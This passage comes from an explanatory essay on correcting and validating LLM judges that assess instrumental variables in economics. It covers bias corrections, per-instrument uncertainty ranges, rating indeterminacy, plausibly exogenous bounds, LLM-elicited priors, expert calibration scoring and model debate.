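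J is the share of valid items the judge accepts minus the share of invalid items it accepts. In the screening example, J is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the judge accepts 40 percent of the list. The formula therefore gives (0.4 − 0.3)/0.5 = 20 percent, which is the true share of valid items.

Suppose a second source of instruments writes more persuasive defences. Only 15 percent of its instruments are valid, but the judge accepts 40 percent of the invalid ones and therefore 46 percent of the whole list. With the error rates from the first source, the formula estimates that (0.46 − 0.3)/0.5 = 32 percent are valid. The second source then appears 12 percentage points better than the first, although it is 5 points worse. Without the correction it would have appeared 6 points better, so the correction doubled a misleading difference. A lower J would make the distortion larger.

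Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded biology answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. In one comparison, a correction with shared error rates made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Separate labels for each group prevent this but cost more. Han's comparison of prompting strategies risks the same reversal.

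### From an average to a single instrument

The corrected average of 2.8 is a poor guide to any one instrument's score. In the example with 1,000 instruments, subtracting 0.6 from a judge's score of 4.0 gives 3.4, but the gaps between the judge's and the economists' scores have a standard deviation of 0.71, so the economists' score for that instrument could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0 to 4.8. More labels would make the 0.6 correction more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

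*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests ways of putting such a range around each score with conformal prediction. This method uses the judge's errors on labelled items to set a range that should contain the human score 90 percent of the time. A wide range is a warning not to rely on the score. But the 90 percent rate is an average across items, so the ranges could miss the human score much more often for an unusual kind of instrument.

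Some errors depend on visible features of the item, and a correction can take those into account. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, present a statistical model called Bridge. Like Han's model of the economists' survey, it gives each item a hidden score and uses cutoffs to turn that score into ratings. The judge's hidden score is a distorted version of the human one:

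judge's hidden score = β × human hidden score + γ × feature

The equation can include several features, such as the length of the text. After estimating β and γ from the labels, researchers can solve the equation for the human score and predict how people would rate an item they have not seen.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge on ratings of model responses and on choices between two responses. They used six judges, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1, from 2025. With 20 to 320 labels and no features, the corrected ratings were closer to people's ratings than the raw ratings were. Bridge did at least as well as a simpler statistical correction, which also helped.

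With features included, Bridge showed that the judges liked long responses less than people did. In choices between two responses, one standard deviation of extra length lowered GPT-4.1's hidden score by 0.54 relative to the human score. If there were only two possible answers, that would reduce the chance of preferring the response from 50 percent to 37 percent. This doesn't contradict Soumik's finding that some judges prefer longer texts with the same content, because Bridge measures how judges differ from people, who may like length even more.

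Judge models may penalise well-studied instruments and favour obscure ones, but the evidence so far is mainly one economist's impression. Bridge could test this by using the number of papers that discuss each instrument as a feature. If γ were negative, the judge would be harsher than economists on well-studied instruments, and Bridge could correct for it. But Bridge can correct only for measured features, and Maia Polo and colleagues warn that leaving out an important one can distort the estimates for the others.

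None of these methods makes a verdict more accurate than the experts' labels. If the economists and the judge overlook the same route from campus housing to earnings, the gap between their scores is zero, and the correction leaves their shared error in place.

### When experts can reasonably disagree

Labels are harder to interpret when a careful expert could defend more than one answer. An exclusion restriction either holds or doesn't, even if nobody can check it, but survey respondents usually judge whether it is plausible enough to rely on, which is less clear-cut. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this problem rating indeterminacy and show that it can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge.

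Suppose an economist assesses 100 instruments and thinks either verdict would be reasonable for 40 of them, but rejects all 40 when forced to choose. The first judge model gives the same assessments but accepts those 40 when forced to choose, so it agrees with the economist on 60 instruments. The second judge also rejects the 40 but gets 20 of the clear cases wrong, so it agrees on 80. The usual test favours the second judge, even though only that judge made real mistakes.

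Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected through forced-choice validation performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected with this approach. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, points out that prediction-powered correction depends on the same human ratings, so it has the same problem.

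The richer labels would suit exclusion restrictions. A panel could report that 90 percent of economists consider "valid" a reasonable verdict and 30 percent consider "invalid" reasonable. An average would combine these opinions into one number, but with the separate percentages a journal could decide to investigate any instrument that at least 20 percent of the panel would reject.

### Asking how large a violation could be

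*Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) offers an alternative to accepting or rejecting an instrument. Few instruments have exactly zero direct effect on the outcome, and a tiny effect may not matter. With this approach, researchers judge how large the direct effect could plausibly be and include that uncertainty in the result.

The method uses the earlier bias formula, in which an instrument with direct effect g and first-stage effect p shifts the estimate by g/p. If g were known, subtracting g/p would remove the bias. Since it isn't, the researcher repeats the calculation for every plausible value of g.

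In the earlier example, the estimate is 0.30 and p is 0.20. Suppose the standard error is 0.05 and experts think that g lies between 0 and 0.04. The corrected estimate then lies between 0.30 − 0.04/0.20 = 0.10 and 0.30. Adding the usual margin of 0.10 at each end gives an interval from 0.00 to 0.40. This interval contains the true effect of 0.10, which the ordinary interval, from 0.20 to 0.40, excludes.

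The same calculation can show how large the direct effect g would have to be to overturn the result. The estimate stops being statistically significant when g reaches about 0.04 and falls to zero when g reaches 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. A reader who finds a direct effect of that size absurd can believe that the treatment has some effect without believing that exclusion holds exactly. Mellon uses similar reasoning to calculate how large the direct effects of weather would have to be to overturn a result. In the rainfall study, if up to a quarter of rain's effect on conflict bypassed growth, each lost point of growth would raise the risk of conflict by between 1.9 and 2.5 points.

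Experts who think some values in the range are more likely than others can give a probability distribution, called a prior. Suppose they expect g to be about 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The corrected estimate is then 0.30 − 0.02/0.20 = 0.20, and its standard error combines the sampling error with the uncertainty about g:

√(0.05² + (0.01/0.20)²) = 0.07

The 95 percent interval runs from 0.06 to 0.34. More data would shrink the first term but not the second, so even an infinite sample would leave an interval from 0.10 to 0.30. That remaining width is the uncertainty that depends on judgment, which an ordinary confidence interval leaves out.

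This lets a judge model list the routes from the instrument to the outcome and estimate the size of each, which is more useful than issuing a verdict. If the model has very little information, it can give a wide range, which the researcher can still use, unlike an abstention from ARGUS. But a model that fails to identify any route will probably give a narrow range around zero, so obscure instruments would still look better than they should.

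### Ranges and priors from language models

An overconfident range for g can make the interval for the effect much too narrow. If the standard deviation of g in the last example should have been 0.03 rather than 0.01, intervals calculated the way we got 0.06 to 0.34 would contain the true effect only 62 percent of the time instead of 95.

The evidence on whether models can give well-calibrated ranges is mixed. In Vivalt's test of economic forecasts, most models' ranges contained the result about as often as they should have. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a ChatGPT model for priors on what affects heart disease and the strength of concrete (*Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression analysis*, 2025). The models got the directions of the effects right, but their more specific priors were often too confident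 and agreed poorly with the data.

Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, used GPT-4o and Claude in place of experts to judge how variables such as sleep, stress and occupation affect each other. One language model proposed 12 causal links and the other confirmed 10. The resulting causal model had lower entropy (less uncertainty in its probabilities) than those from human experts or statistical methods, which Shaposhnyk and colleagues take as a sign of confidence and precision. However, a causal model with low entropy can still be wrong, and two language models may agree because they share a mistake. The second language model may have been more useful for naming common causes missing from the dataset, including depression, income and flexible working hours.

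These studies concern total effects or causal links, and the range for a total effect can be good even when the range for a direct effect is bad.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Risk analysts have long faced a similar problem with human experts, for example when they need the probability of a rare accident. In Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model, experts also answer "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a value that the truth should fall below 5 percent of the time, one for 50 percent and one for 95 percent.

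The analysts weight each expert by the product of two scores, calibration and information. Calibration measures whether the truth falls outside the expert's ranges about as often as it should. With 20 seed questions, the truth should fall outside about two of the 90 percent ranges. An expert who misses eight is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would miss that many less than once in a thousand times. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by giving a very wide one. The analysts can give zero weight to experts with very poor calibration.

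The same could be done for judge models, and in some ways more easily, because a model can answer hundreds of seed questions in an afternoon. The questions would have to be about results that appeared after the model's training, as in Vivalt's test, because the model could otherwise remember the answers. Researchers would also have to repeat the scoring for each new version. Even if several models score well, researchers should not count them as separate experts if they make the same errors.

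The hardest part is finding seed questions that resemble the real one. Forecasts of total effects are easy to score but test the wrong skill. Better questions would come from comparisons like Sarsons's, in places where the instrument barely affects the treatment. If a model's ranges proved accurate across fifty such cases, we would have some reason to trust its range for g elsewhere.

### Two models on opposite sides

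A judge can also read a debate between two models that argue opposite sides. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so even a judge who knows less than the debaters can pick the right side.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that judges did better with a debate than with advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges also did better with a debate than with no help when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see, but results on other tasks were mixed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19. Those who read a debate between two models were about 10 percent more accurate than those who consulted one model, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

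Both studies used questions with known answers, and the debaters could often point to evidence that settled them. In a debate about an exclusion restriction, however, evidence can settle the question only in the critic's favour. Palta and colleagues give a further reason for caution, because reading an argument on each side did not make their judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The arguments did not respond to each other, though, so this was not a full debate.

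A debate about an instrument may be more useful for finding routes than for deciding a winner. If the critic objects that colleges with more housing are richer, the debaters can argue about how much college wealth raises earnings, which data can help to answer. The economist can then use the debaters' range for g and widen it to allow for routes that neither of them mentioned.
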